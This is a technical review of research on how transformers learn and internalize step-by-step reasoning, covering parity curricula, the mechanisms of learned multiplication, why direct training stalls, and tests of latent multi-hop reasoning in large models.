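Huang and colleagues checked the theory with a four-layer network of this design, using 30-bit inputs in which 16 of the bits counted toward the parity. The error jumped each time they blanked out a level, then quickly fell back. After 2,000 updates, the network answered every test problem correctly, and each layer attended almost entirely to the two correct tokens for each result. To use the method on a language model, researchers would need some way to divide ordinary reasoning into levels like those already present in the parity problem.

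### One bit at a time in a single layer

Tsilivis and colleagues proved a similar result for a network with only one layer. Their written steps are running parities. If the hidden bits are 2, 3, 5 and 8, the first step is bit 2, the second is the parity of bits 2 and 3, and so on until the last step, the parity of all four, which is the answer. They remove one step per phase, starting with the first.

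In simplified form, the network computes

output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ),

where the x's are the input bits and the w's are weights that training adjusts. The fixed function σ gives 0 for even whole numbers and 1 for odd ones, with straight lines in between.

| Phase | Next token to predict after the input | Bits with weight −1 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parity of bit 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Parity of bits 2 and 3 | 2, 3 |
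| 3 | Parity of bits 2, 3 and 5 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 4 | Parity of bits 2, 3, 5 and 8 | 2, 3, 5, 8 |

All the other weights are zero. If the four hidden bits are 1, 1, 0 and 1, the final sum is −3, which is odd, so the output is 1.

The table shows why the curriculum helps. At the start of phase 4, the network already computes the parity of bits 2, 3 and 5 exactly, so its output differs from the new target only when bit 8 is 1. This pattern of errors identifies the missing bit. A network trained from scratch on the final answer gets no such signal, because it has to find all four bits before any of them helps predict the answer.

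The theorem sets the learning rate at c/n and uses T = ⌈Cn⌉ updates per phase, where c and C are constants and the brackets mean rounding up. Each phase needs a new batch of at least

Cn³ log(kT/δ)

examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final network then gives the right answer for every one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, in one forward pass. The total computing time grows polynomially with n. This is exact internalization in the paper's sense, meaning that one pass of the final network gives the same answer on every input as the earlier network gave after writing all its steps.

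The proof again assumes that only the attention weights that depend on position are trained, and that they are rounded to whole numbers after each phase. It also replaces standard attention with a simpler linear form. The most important assumption is that the fixed function σ already handles odd and even totals of any size.

The networks in the two theorems both learned from written steps, but they work differently. Huang and colleagues' network computes every intermediate result, one level per layer. Tsilivis and colleagues' final network adds up the hidden bits and checks whether the total is odd, without computing any of the running parities. This is an exact shortcut of the kind Liu and colleagues described. In both cases, the design of the network largely determined the method in advance. Training on written steps therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will go on following them internally.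 Researchers have to look inside an ordinary transformer to learn what it does, as Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) did with a multiplication model in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*

### Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs

Tsilivis and colleagues also trained ordinary GPT-2-style networks, in which no part of the solution is fixed. The main task was to add a sequence of 15, 20 or 25 numbers modulo some n, with the running totals as written steps. They trained 30 four-layer networks for each task and counted a run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 95 percent. Direct training failed, but training with written steps succeeded on both new problems like the training data and problems with unusually large numbers. Internalization often succeeded on problems like the training data but much less often on the large numbers, where accuracy declined as the steps disappeared.

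The size of the totals may explain this weakness. With modulus 7 and 25 numbers, the training totals average 75 and rarely differ from that by more than 20. In the large-number test, they average 120. A network that writes its steps never has to handle such a total, because it reduces the result modulo 7 after each addition. A shallow network that has internalized the steps has to reduce the sum of many numbers at once, and sums that large almost never occurred in its training. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in networks that count 1s.

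The theorem can guarantee perfect accuracy on every input because its fixed σ is correct for totals of any size. An ordinary network has to learn that function from the totals in its training data. Tsilivis and colleagues consider this difference the main reason for the mismatch.

Among networks with about the same number of weights, wide ones with four layers internalized a 25-step sum more often than narrow ones with 25 layers. Some networks with a single layer also succeeded. These shallow networks could not have internalized the sum by simply moving each written step into its own layer, because they had fewer layers than steps.

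Difficulty also depended on the modulus, with sums modulo 11 or 13 harder to internalize than sums modulo 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues note that a network can split a sum modulo 12 into sums modulo 3 and modulo 4 and combine the results. They prove that this allows a much smaller network, but a prime modulus can't be split this way because it has no smaller factors. They conjecture that the smaller solution is also easier to learn. If so, the prime modulus 23 that Lin and colleagues used for their arithmetic chains would be a hard case, although Tsilivis and colleagues tested moduli only up to 17.

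The loss of accuracy on unfamiliar inputs may be partly avoidable. In a further experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues trained a network on chains of all lengths from the start instead of in stages, with an extra token in the prompt that set the length of the response. The network could then answer at once or write out its full working. When it wrote out its full working, it did better on unfamiliar inputs than a network trained in stages, which had lost accuracy on those inputs as its written steps were removed.

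## What does a model that has learned multiplication this way compute, and why does direct training stall?

A small transformer that learned four-digit multiplication by stepwise internalization pairs up the digits in its first layer, and in its second layer gathers the pairs it needs for each digit of the answer. This is closer to working column by column than to the written steps in its training data. The same network trained directly learns the outer digits of the answer but fails to learn the middle ones. Direct training can work, though, and several teams have used it to teach transformers to multiply without written steps by changing the mix of problems, the format of the numbers or the training loss.

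### Two networks of the same size

Bai and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on 80,800 problems, each multiplying two four-digit numbers. They chose four-digit numbers because this was the simplest case in which direct training failed and stepwise internalization worked. The smallest network that showed this difference had two layers with four attention heads each. They reversed the digits, as Deng and colleagues had, and used the same schedule for removing the written steps.

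| Training | Layers | Whole answers right | Single digits right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise internalization | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Direct | 2 | about 1% | about 81% |
| Direct | 12 | about 1% | about 80% |

The internalized network finished learning after 13 passes through the training data. The directly trained network had levelled off by then and was no better after 60. Its accuracy on individual digits is compatible with its accuracy on whole answers, because failing at a few digit positions makes almost every answer wrong. A network that guesses two of the eight digits at random gets both right only 1 percent of the time.

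### The arithmetic behind each digit

Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units digits. Each digit of the answer comes from a column of products plus a carry:

sₖ = the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10

rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋

Here cₖ is the digit of the answer, rₖ is the carry to the next column, and the carry into the first column is zero. Bai and colleagues focus on ĉₖ, the running value, because it determines both the digit and the carry. One of their sample problems is 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965:

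| Digit of the answer | Products in the column | Sum | Carry in | Running value | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Tens | 3×5, 1×1 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 3×5, 3×1, 1×0 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| Thousands | 8×5, 3×1, 3×0, 1×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| Ten thousands | 8×1, 3×0, 3×5 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| Hundred thousands | 8×0, 3×5 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| Millions | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
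| Ten millions | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For the hundreds digit, the three products add up to 18. Adding the carry of 1 from the tens makes 19, so the digit is 9 and the new carry is 1.

The network writes the units digit first, so its input includes all the lower digits when it predicts the next one. But those digits don't determine the carry. In this example, the hundreds and thousands digits are both 9, but one column carries 1 and the other 4. To get the carry right, the network also needs information about the products in the earlier columns. The thousands digit depends on 10 of the 16 digit products, and the hundred-thousands digit depends on 15.

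### Storing pairs of digits and collecting them later

In the internalized network, each first-layer head attends to just two digits at a time, one from each factor. The result stays in the state at that position, where the second layer can find it. Bai and colleagues traced this for the hundreds digit by averaging the attention patterns over 1,000 new problems. With the digits of the sample problem filled in, the second-layer heads collect these pairs:

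| Where the pairs are stored | Pairs | Products | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units digit of the second factor | a₂ and b₀ | 3×5 | Hundreds column |
| Hundreds digit of the second factor | a₁ and b₁, a₀ and b₂ | 3×1, 1×0 | Hundreds column |
| Units digit of the answer | a₁ and b₀, a₀ and b₁ | 3×5, 1×1 | Carry from the tens |

The product of the two units digits also affects the carry, but only slightly, and Bai and colleagues couldn't tell how the network obtains it. They found similar patterns for the other digits of the answer.

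The network apparently collects the tens products a second time to work out the carry, which makes sense because it has only two layers. The running value for one digit appears only after the second layer's attention step, and there is no later attention step to bring it to the next position. The only result the network can pass on is therefore the digit it has written.

The written steps multiply the whole of 8331 by one digit of 5015 at a time and keep a running total of the rows, such as 41,655 + 83,310 = 124,965. The network instead groups the same products by column. The pairs it collects are the ones needed to compute a column, though Bai and colleagues didn't test whether it also holds the row totals. Internalization seems to have kept the products but changed the order in which the network combines them.

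### Evidence from changed digits and probes

Two tests support this account. In the first, Bai and colleagues randomly replaced one digit of a factor and measured how much the score of each answer digit changed, using 1,000 problems for each combination. In the internalized network, the effects matched the arithmetic. Each factor digit influenced the answer from its own column upwards, most strongly in the columns its products entered directly. In the directly trained network, many of the links between the factors' early digits and the answer's middle digits were missing.

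The second test used linear probes trained to predict the running value from the state just after attention in the second layer. The probes made much smaller errors on the internalized network than on the directly trained one from the hundreds digit to the millions digit.

The first test is stronger than the second because it changes the input and observes the output. The attention patterns show where each head gets its information, but not whether the answer depends on it. Activation patching at the storage positions would test that dependence directly, for example by replacing the stored pair 3×5 with 3×6 and checking whether the hundreds digit changes as predicted.

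### Digits as positions on a dial

When a head attends to two digits, its output is a weighted sum of two vectors:

αAᵢ + (1 − α)Bⱼ.

Aᵢ and Bⱼ are the vectors for the two digits, and α is the share of attention that goes to the first. Each digit has ten possible values, so there are 100 possible outputs. In a three-dimensional plot, they form ten clusters, one for each value of one digit. Within each cluster, the ten values of the other digit form a smaller copy of the shape that the clusters form together. Mathematicians call such a set of sums a Minkowski sum.

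Bai and colleagues describe this as how the network represents products, though strictly speaking, adding two vectors records which two digits are involved rather than multiplying them. A feed-forward network can then turn that record into a contribution to the column.

The digits themselves have a regular code. Bai and colleagues found that they could largely reconstruct the network's values for a digit n from six functions:

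1, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5) and (−1)ⁿ.

The first is a constant. The next two place the digit on a dial with ten positions, and the two after that on a dial with five, where 2 and 7 share a position. The last separates even digits from odd ones. This is a Fourier code, which builds a pattern out of waves of different frequencies. It suits column sums because adding a fixed amount turns the dial, and 0 follows 9.

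In the network's final states, the five-position dial and the even-odd distinction stand out most. The even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits another, and the two stack into a pentagonal prism in which digits that differ by 5 face each other. The directly trained network's final states show no obvious pattern.

The six functions account for 84 percent of the variation in the digit embeddings, 95 percent in the last feed-forward weights and 99 percent in the final states. Each fit covers only ten values, so the same functions would explain about 56 percent of the variation in ten random numbers on average, well below the result for the final states. Bai and colleagues describe the code but didn't disrupt it to see whether accuracy falls.

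### Where direct training gets stuck

Bai and colleagues tracked the loss on each answer digit during direct training. The network soon learned the units, tens and leading digits, and later the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four digits from the thousands to the millions. All the gradient then came from these four digits, because they were the only source of error left, but their loss stayed flat. The 12-layer network showed the same pattern.

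The outer digits are easier for different reasons. The units digit depends on a single product and the tens digit on three. The leading digit depends mostly on the size of the two factors. In the sample problem, 8 × 5 = 40, so the answer probably starts with a 4, and the network has all the other digits as input by the time it writes this one.

According to Bai and colleagues, direct training leads the network to a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, which lacks the long-range dependencies that the middle digits require. To test this, they trained the two-layer network again without written steps but added a second objective. A linear predictor attached to two heads in the second layer had to give the running value at each digit of the answer:

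loss = next-token loss + λ × average of (z − ĉₖ)².

Here z is the prediction, λ sets the weight of the extra term, and the average covers both heads and all eight digits. With the extra term, the network reached 99 percent accuracy. It learned the outer digits first, as before, then worked inwards, learning the hundred-thousands digit last. It also stored pairs in its first layer, much like the internalized network, but one of its second-layer heads attended to all the necessary digits at once.

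The experiment confirms that two layers are enough and that the problem lies in training. Theory also suggests that modestly sized transformers with standard numerical precision can multiply integers, according to *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*. It is less clear that distance makes training hard. The extra objective gives the network the correct intermediate value for every digit, which is the kind of supervision that written steps provide. It would therefore also help if the final answer alone provided too little training signal, as in the parity problems.

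The arithmetic makes this second explanation plausible. Suppose a network has learned to compute all but one of the products that contribute to a middle digit. Its best guess is that the missing product ends in 0, which is true for only 27 of the 100 pairs of digits. With several products missing, it does little better than chance. Learning each additional product therefore barely improves its predictions until the set is nearly complete.

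### Learning from the outside in

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained six-layer transformers on several arithmetic tasks and recorded when each digit became reliable. When multiplying a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, the networks learned the digits from both ends, as Bai and colleagues' network did. When adding four three-digit numbers, they learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last. The school method starts with the units, since each carry comes from the digit to its right.

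Reversing the answer, so that the network wrote the units digit first, didn't change the order of learning for addition, but it made learning slower overall. Larger networks, with up to 100 million weights, and a pretrained model with a billion weights showed the same order.

Zhao and colleagues explain this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. In a sum of four random numbers, knowing the first digit of one number helps predict the first digit of the total, but knowing its units digit doesn't help predict the last digit of the total, because the other three numbers make every outcome equally likely. The network therefore starts with the higher digits, where the correlation is easiest to find. Once it can predict them, it has information about the carries, and when the carry out of a column is known, a single digit in that column helps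 predict the result.

To test this, they replaced the thousands digit of each answer with a random one. The network then failed to learn the lower digits, with error rates close to the 90 percent expected from guessing. It also failed when they kept the correct digit but removed it from the training objective, so noise in the answers wasn't the cause.

This account also explains why the networks learn the units digit early in multiplication but late in addition. On both tasks, they start with what a single input digit helps predict. In multiplication, the units digit of one factor can narrow down the last digit of the answer. If it is 0, the answer ends in 0, and if it is 5, the answer ends in 0 or 5. A single input digit helps least in predicting the middle digits of a product of two four-digit numbers.

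### Is distance really the problem?

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, rejects Bai and colleagues' diagnosis. (This is not the Wei behind *SIM-CoT*.) Attention gives a transformer direct access to every earlier token, so it would be surprising if distance were the obstacle. And each step of long multiplication on paper involves only neighbouring digits. Wei concludes that the long-range dependency comes from writing the numbers in a line and processing them in a fixed number of layers, not from multiplication itself.

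To show this, Wei arranges binary multiplication on a grid. The cell in row i and column j starts with the product aᵢbⱼ, which is 0 or 1. At every step, values move diagonally towards the first column, each arriving in the row for its place value. Each cell in that column keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next row. Every cell uses information only from its immediate neighbours.

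A neural cellular automaton, a small network that applies the same rule to every cell repeatedly, learned this procedure with 321 weights. It trained for 15 seconds on numbers of two to six bits. When it ran until the grid stopped changing, it gave the right product in every test, with numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Two small transformers, one with rotary embeddings, received the same grid and training. They predicted single steps perfectly, but when they applied their own rule repeatedly, accuracy fell to zero on numbers longer than those in training.

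The result shows how much the layout matters, but it says little about why direct training stalls. The automaton gets considerable help:

- The grid already contains all the products, so the network never has to find out which digits to multiply.
- A second input to each cell says whether its value is odd or even, which makes the carry easy to compute.
- Training supplies the correct next state for a great variety of intermediate states, so it resembles training with written steps more than direct training.
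- The automaton can take as many steps as it needs, 4,106 for the longest numbers.

A carry may still have to cross the whole number, but it does so in many short steps instead of one long one, and Wei doesn't count this as a long-range dependency. A transformer with two layers can't replace one long step with many short ones. The transformers in the comparison failed to repeat a learned step on longer numbers. Bai and colleagues' experiments use a different task, multiplication at a fixed length, which Wei accepts that transformers can fit.

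*Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence against distance as the explanation. They had a one-layer transformer multiply two five-digit numbers and controlled which digits of the second number could be nonzero. The model got 99 percent of the answers right when only the units digit could be nonzero, but only 22 percent when the first digit could be as well, as in 57257 × 50002.

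In that case, most errors fell on the two digits of the answer where the partial results, 57257 × 2 and 57257 × 50000, overlap. Accuracy was 34 and 43 percent on those digits and at least 96 percent on all the others. The network could therefore use a digit at either end of the second number, but it couldn't add the two results where they overlapped. When all five digits of the second number could vary, accuracy was almost perfect on the first and last digits of the answer and between 9 and 14 percent on the six in the middle. Bai and colleagues saw the same pattern, and here accuracy is lower where more products overlap. However, a single layer may lack the capacity for these sums, but the two-layer network does have it.

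### Direct training that worked

The clearest success came two years before Bai and colleagues' paper. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch, without written steps, on 300,000 products. The factors had between one and five digits, with every length equally likely. Padding all the numbers with zeros to the same length and reversing the digits of the product made a large difference.

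| Format | Example | 4 by 4 digits | 5 by 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73866 × 1001 = 73939866 | 8% | 1% |
| Reversed product | 73866 × 1001 = 66893937 | 28% | 2% |
| Padding | 73866 × 01001 = 0073939866 | 73% | 59% |
| Both | 73866 × 01001 = 6689393700 | 100% | 100% |

When trained on factors of up to 15 digits, a network using the same method was almost perfect at multiplying two 12-digit numbers and 84 percent accurate on two 15-digit numbers. Each pair of lengths appeared in only about 1,300 of the 300,000 training problems, so the network must have transferred much of what it learned from one length to another.

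Shen and colleagues' explanation is that padding lets a single rule cover easy and hard problems. In 00003 × 00007, only one digit product is nonzero, and the digits are in the same positions as in a full-length problem. The network can learn this product in isolation and reuse it. If direct training stalls because finding one product at a time brings no improvement, easy problems in the same format remove that obstacle. Bai and colleagues' training data, already written in reverse digit order, contained only four-digit factors and so had no such easy problems. Shen and colleagues also trained for much longer, making 300 passes through a larger dataset, which may also have helped.

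Qiu and colleagues found a similar combination for products of two five-digit numbers. They made the network deeper, reversed the answer and added problems whose second factor had only one free digit. Depth and reversal without the easy problems gave 9 percent accuracy, while all three together gave 99.9 percent. Too many easy problems were harmful as well, because the network then saw too few hard ones. Accuracy rose with the number of layers, and much sooner when the answer was reversed:

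| Layers | Ordinary answer | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 34% |
| 4 | 8% | 97% |
| 8 | 65% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 79% | 99.9% |

A later paper, *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), attributes the 99.9 percent to depth and reversal alone. Its figures match the 12-layer row above, so this is probably the same experiment. The earlier paper's 9 percent suggests that the easy problems mattered too.

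Scale can also help when the digits are in ordinary order. In *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023) trained models called MathGLM on up to 50 million arithmetic problems of many kinds. The models wrote out the steps of long expressions but gave the product of any two numbers without intermediate steps. As the models grew from 10 million to 2 billion weights, accuracy rose from 80 to 95 percent on four-digit factors and from 42 to 90 percent on five-digit factors. Even the smallest of these models did far better than the directly trained networks of Bai and colleagues, who cite the 95 percent as a sign that scaling falls short.

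The remaining results are mixed. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) reports that a small GPT trained on two-, three- and four-digit factors together got 81 percent of four-digit multiplications right, and none with longer factors. In Deng and colleagues' 2023 experiments, the pretrained GPT-2 Medium reached 76 percent accuracy on four-digit factors after direct training, while the larger GPT-2 Large reached only 34 percent. All their directly trained GPT-2 models got only 1 to 2 percent right on five-digit factors.

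Training on more problems of the same size doesn't seem to be enough. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes GPT-2 networks trained from scratch on 808,000 products, ten times as many as Bai and colleagues used. When few or none of the examples included written steps, accuracy stayed close to zero for factors of four, five and seven digits.

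One method succeeded without easy problems, intermediate values or a larger model. In *Seq-VCR*, Arefin, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) found that the internal states of a GPT-2 fine-tuned on multiplication became too similar in the middle layers. They added a loss term that encourages each dimension of the states to vary across problems and discourages different dimensions from varying together. They also put two blank "pause" tokens between the question and the answer, giving the network extra positions to work in. With these changes, the pretrained 12-layer GPT-2 got 99.5 percent of five-digit products right, compared with none after ordinary fine-tuning.

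Neither change provides any information about multiplication, so a network can get past the plateau without being told which values to compute. Bai and colleagues had hoped for a general remedy of this kind because their own extra loss works only for multiplication. Arefin and colleagues measured how varied the states were but didn't trace the calculation, so it's unclear whether their network collects products the way the internalized one does.

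## Do large pretrained models compute the chain when they must answer at once?

Large pretrained models sometimes compute the chain, but the evidence is stronger for short chains of facts than for arithmetic. Given a city, Qwen2.5-7B can name the capital of its country, and experiments show that it works out the unnamed country on the way. On two-step sums, the same model often answers correctly without appearing to carry the intermediate result forward. Accuracy without written steps has risen steeply since 2024, but at the start of 2026 leading models were still at or near chance on chains of four facts.

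### The subtraction test on models from 2024

Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to solve their arithmetic problems and output only the final result. In one problem, a = 4 + 14, c = a - 12 and s = 6 - c, so s is 0. They kept only problems whose intermediate results stay between 0 and 22, so the models didn't need to know about arithmetic modulo 23. They excluded responses where a model wrote down its steps anyway.

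The main comparison used three-step problems, because the models did too badly on longer ones that subtract a variable. On four-step problems with a single subtracted variable, GPT-4o got less than 35 percent right, and the open models did only slightly better than guessing. Lin and colleagues used 100 problems for each number of subtracted variables, from zero to two. They presented each problem in forward order, in reverse order, and shuffled so that the third step came first and the second last.

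GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent with no subtracted variables to about 30 percent with two, whatever the order. The number of steps mattered much less. GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. This is hard to explain if the main obstacle is having too few layers.

The researchers also turned the equations into word problems about apples, and accuracy dropped in the same way:

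| Model | Premise order | No subtracted variables | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Forward | 94% | 47% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | Reverse | 93% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | Shuffled | 88% | 39% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Forward | 98% | 79% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reverse | 91% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Shuffled | 85% | 64% | 20% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that large models probably rely on the same shortcut as their small network, adding the numbers with their written signs. This explains why accuracy falls, but not why it stays so high. A model that used only the shortcut would get almost every problem with a subtracted variable wrong, but Claude got up to 79 percent of them right. Its accuracy with two subtracted variables also ranged from 5 percent in reverse order to 35 percent in forward order, which the shortcut can't explain because it ignores order. Both models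 apparently did some of the computation that the shortcut skips, though not reliably.

### Arithmetic by the end of 2025

Ryan Greenblatt tested a wider range of models in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). The arithmetic problems were random expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers from -99 to 99, such as

(77 - -56) - (-65 - (((-35 × 23) // 30) × -68)),

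where // means dividing and rounding down. The innermost product is -805. Dividing by 30 gives -27, and multiplying by -68 gives 1,836. Subtracting this from -65 gives -1,901, and subtracting that from 133 gives 2,034. Five of the six operations form a single chain, and two of them subtract an earlier result. Adding signed numbers is no use here.

Each prompt included ten solved examples and told the model to give just the number. Greenblatt also tried repeating the problem ten times before the model answered.

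| Model | Problem given once | Problem given ten times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 42.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% |

The best models did much better than GPT-4o, but progress was uneven, and GPT-5.1 did no better than GPT-4o. The Gemini scores are less certain because Google's models have no setting that turns off written reasoning. Greenblatt instead wrote the start of the answer for them and marked any response with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that the models still used hidden reasoning, which would make their scores too high.

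In a larger run, one extra copy of the problem in the prompt raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46 to 55 percent, even though the copy contained no new information. Four extra copies raised it to 60 percent, and further copies added almost nothing. Meaningless filler also helped, with accuracy reaching 59 percent when the numbers from 1 to 100 followed the problem.

Extra tokens give the network more positions at which to calculate in parallel, but they can't lengthen the longest chain of calculations that fits into a forward pass, because information still moves up through the same layers. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model describes the same benefit from filler and gives the same explanation. Repeating the problem may also help because every premise in the second copy can attend to all the premises in the first. That could supply the extra positions that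 a causal transformer needs to put shuffled premises in order. Greenblatt measured only accuracy, so nobody knows whether large models use the extra positions for this.

Greenblatt also collected 907 fairly easy competition problems. Opus 4.5 solved 45 percent of them when it had to answer immediately, 51 percent when the prompt also repeated the problem five times, and 91 percent when it could write out up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Better-known collections were unsuitable for this test because Opus 4.5 had most likely memorized many of the answers. It solved 80 to 90 percent of past problems from major American school competitions without written steps, and its accuracy did not depend on how hard the problems were.

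These results don't show whether newer models still have GPT-4o's particular weakness, because Greenblatt's scores combine all the problems. Finding out would require grouping the problems by how many steps subtract an earlier result, as Lin and colleagues did.

### Chains of facts

In January 2026, Greenblatt published a similar test of fact chains, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. One question is which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.

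A test like this has to rule out direct links between the start of the chain and the answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training. Greenblatt instead combined largely unrelated facts and made sure that always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent. Greenblatt used facts the models already knew, because Balesni and colleagues had found that models have much more trouble combining invented facts learned in later training.

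| Model | Filler | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | None | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Counting to 300 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Counting to 300 | 60% | 34% |

The much older GPT-4 scored 10 percent on two hops and 4 percent on three. On four hops, every model was at or near chance. Using better-known facts raised Opus 4's two-hop score from 31 to 52 percent but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 60 to 53.

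Two further experiments fit what researchers have found in small networks. In one, the prompt contained a table of all possible facts for each hop, so the model could look up the facts instead of recalling them. When the prompt also repeated the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered all two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75 percent of four-hop questions. The model could therefore follow long chains when attention could fetch the facts from the prompt.

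The other experiment compared facts a model can recall at the same time with facts it must recall one after another. Opus 4.5 correctly added two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, 86 percent of the time. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number was the sum of two such numbers, its accuracy was 7 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89 to 36 percent. Similarly, the small transformers of Wang and colleagues learned to compare any two facts but not to chain facts they had seen only separately.

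The timing of the lookups may be part of the problem in large models too. Pan and colleagues describe work by Biran and colleagues (2024), who found that many two-hop failures occurred because the model identified the bridge entity too late. Biran and colleagues copied internal states from a higher layer into a lower one and reran the rest of the network. This could correct the errors, which suggests that the models already had the second fact but had passed the layers that could supply it.

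### Why a readable value may be neither computed nor used

Researchers have also looked for intermediate results in the internal states of large models. In an early attempt, *LLMs Do Not Think Step-by-Step in Implicit Reasoning* (2024), Yu trained probes on the last token before the answer and rarely found intermediate results.

This is weak evidence, because such probes can miss even a digit that appears in the question. Aur Shalev Merin's *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* shows this with school word problems, using ten copies of each that are identical except for the last digit of one number. Any difference between the ten internal states at the last token of the prompt must come from that digit. Subtracting the average of the ten states removes what the copies share. A linear probe trained on the resulting differences from other problems is then tested on predicting the digit.

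The test used two standard models and two looped language models from the Ouro family, which run their layers up to four times. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The ranges cover different depths within each model.

| Model | Ordinary probe | Probe on sets of ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 15–23% | 92–97% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 14–17% | 72–92% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12–14% | 75–98% |
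| Qwen2.5-7B | 13–27% | 58–99% |

The digit was present in all four models, but its effect on the state was small compared with the differences between word problems. Training the ordinary probe on about 45,000 questions raised its best score to only 52 percent.

A successful probe can be just as misleading. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence about a park with 43 red benches, and in Ouro-1.4B the new probe could read both the number and the colour almost perfectly at the end of the prompt. If every word leaves a trace there, a probe that finds the value of b in b = 2 + 3 may be combining traces of the 2 and the 3, even if the network has not added them.

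To allow for this, Shalev Merin compares each probe with a baseline probe that receives only the digits from the question, each coded separately. If the network held only separate copies of the digits, a linear probe could do no better than this baseline. A higher score shows that the network has combined the digits in some way, though not necessarily by adding them. A network that mixes its inputs thoroughly may let a probe read both a + b and a - b, whichever one the problem asks for.

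A further test uses pairs of problems that differ only in whether they add or subtract. After removing what the copied digits explain, Shalev Merin measures how much of the remaining variation in the states each value accounts for. Let P be the share for a + b minus the share for a - b on the addition problems, and let M be the reverse on the subtraction problems. The score is

I = (P + M) / 2.

If the network only mixes its inputs in a way that favours sums, P is positive and M is negative by the same amount, so I is zero. If it carries out the operation in the problem, P and M are both positive.

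Even then, the model might not use the value. The last test replaces only the part of the state that represents the value, not the part that represents the copied digits, and checks whether the answer changes.

### An unnamed country and an unwritten sum

Qwen2.5-7B passed this last test on a chain of two facts. The prompt named a city and asked for the capital of its country, and the model answered without writing the country's name. Shalev Merin took the model's state at the last token of the city's name and replaced the part that represented the country with one that represented another country. In 79 percent of 1,038 pairs, the model then gave the other country's capital. A direct link from the city to the answer wouldn't produce this, so the model must have worked out the country and used it.

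A simple classifier could also identify the country from the state at the last token of the prompt 92 to 100 percent of the time from layer 12 upward. But replacing that entire state had no effect on the answer at any layer tested up to layer 20. Such a classifier could not have shown that the model used the country at the other position but not at this one.

Arithmetic gave a different result. Kudo and colleagues had argued in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026) that models work out intermediate results only when they write the steps, not when they read the problem. Shalev Merin tested Qwen2.5-7B on their two-step problems with single-digit numbers, and the model solved 69 percent without writing any steps.

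To see whether the model carries the intermediate result forward, Shalev Merin paired problems that have the same answer but different values of b. For example:

| Problem | b | a |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3 | 5 | 6 |
| a = 2 + b, b = 1 + 3 | 4 | 6 |
| First problem with b from the second | 4 | 5 |

If the model computes b and passes it on, inserting states from the second problem into the first should give 5, an answer that belongs to neither problem. Shalev Merin replaced the states at all five tokens between b's equation and the token that predicts the answer, in every layer. The model gave the expected answer in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of pairs, compared with 88 to 90 percent after replacing the states at the digit that differed.

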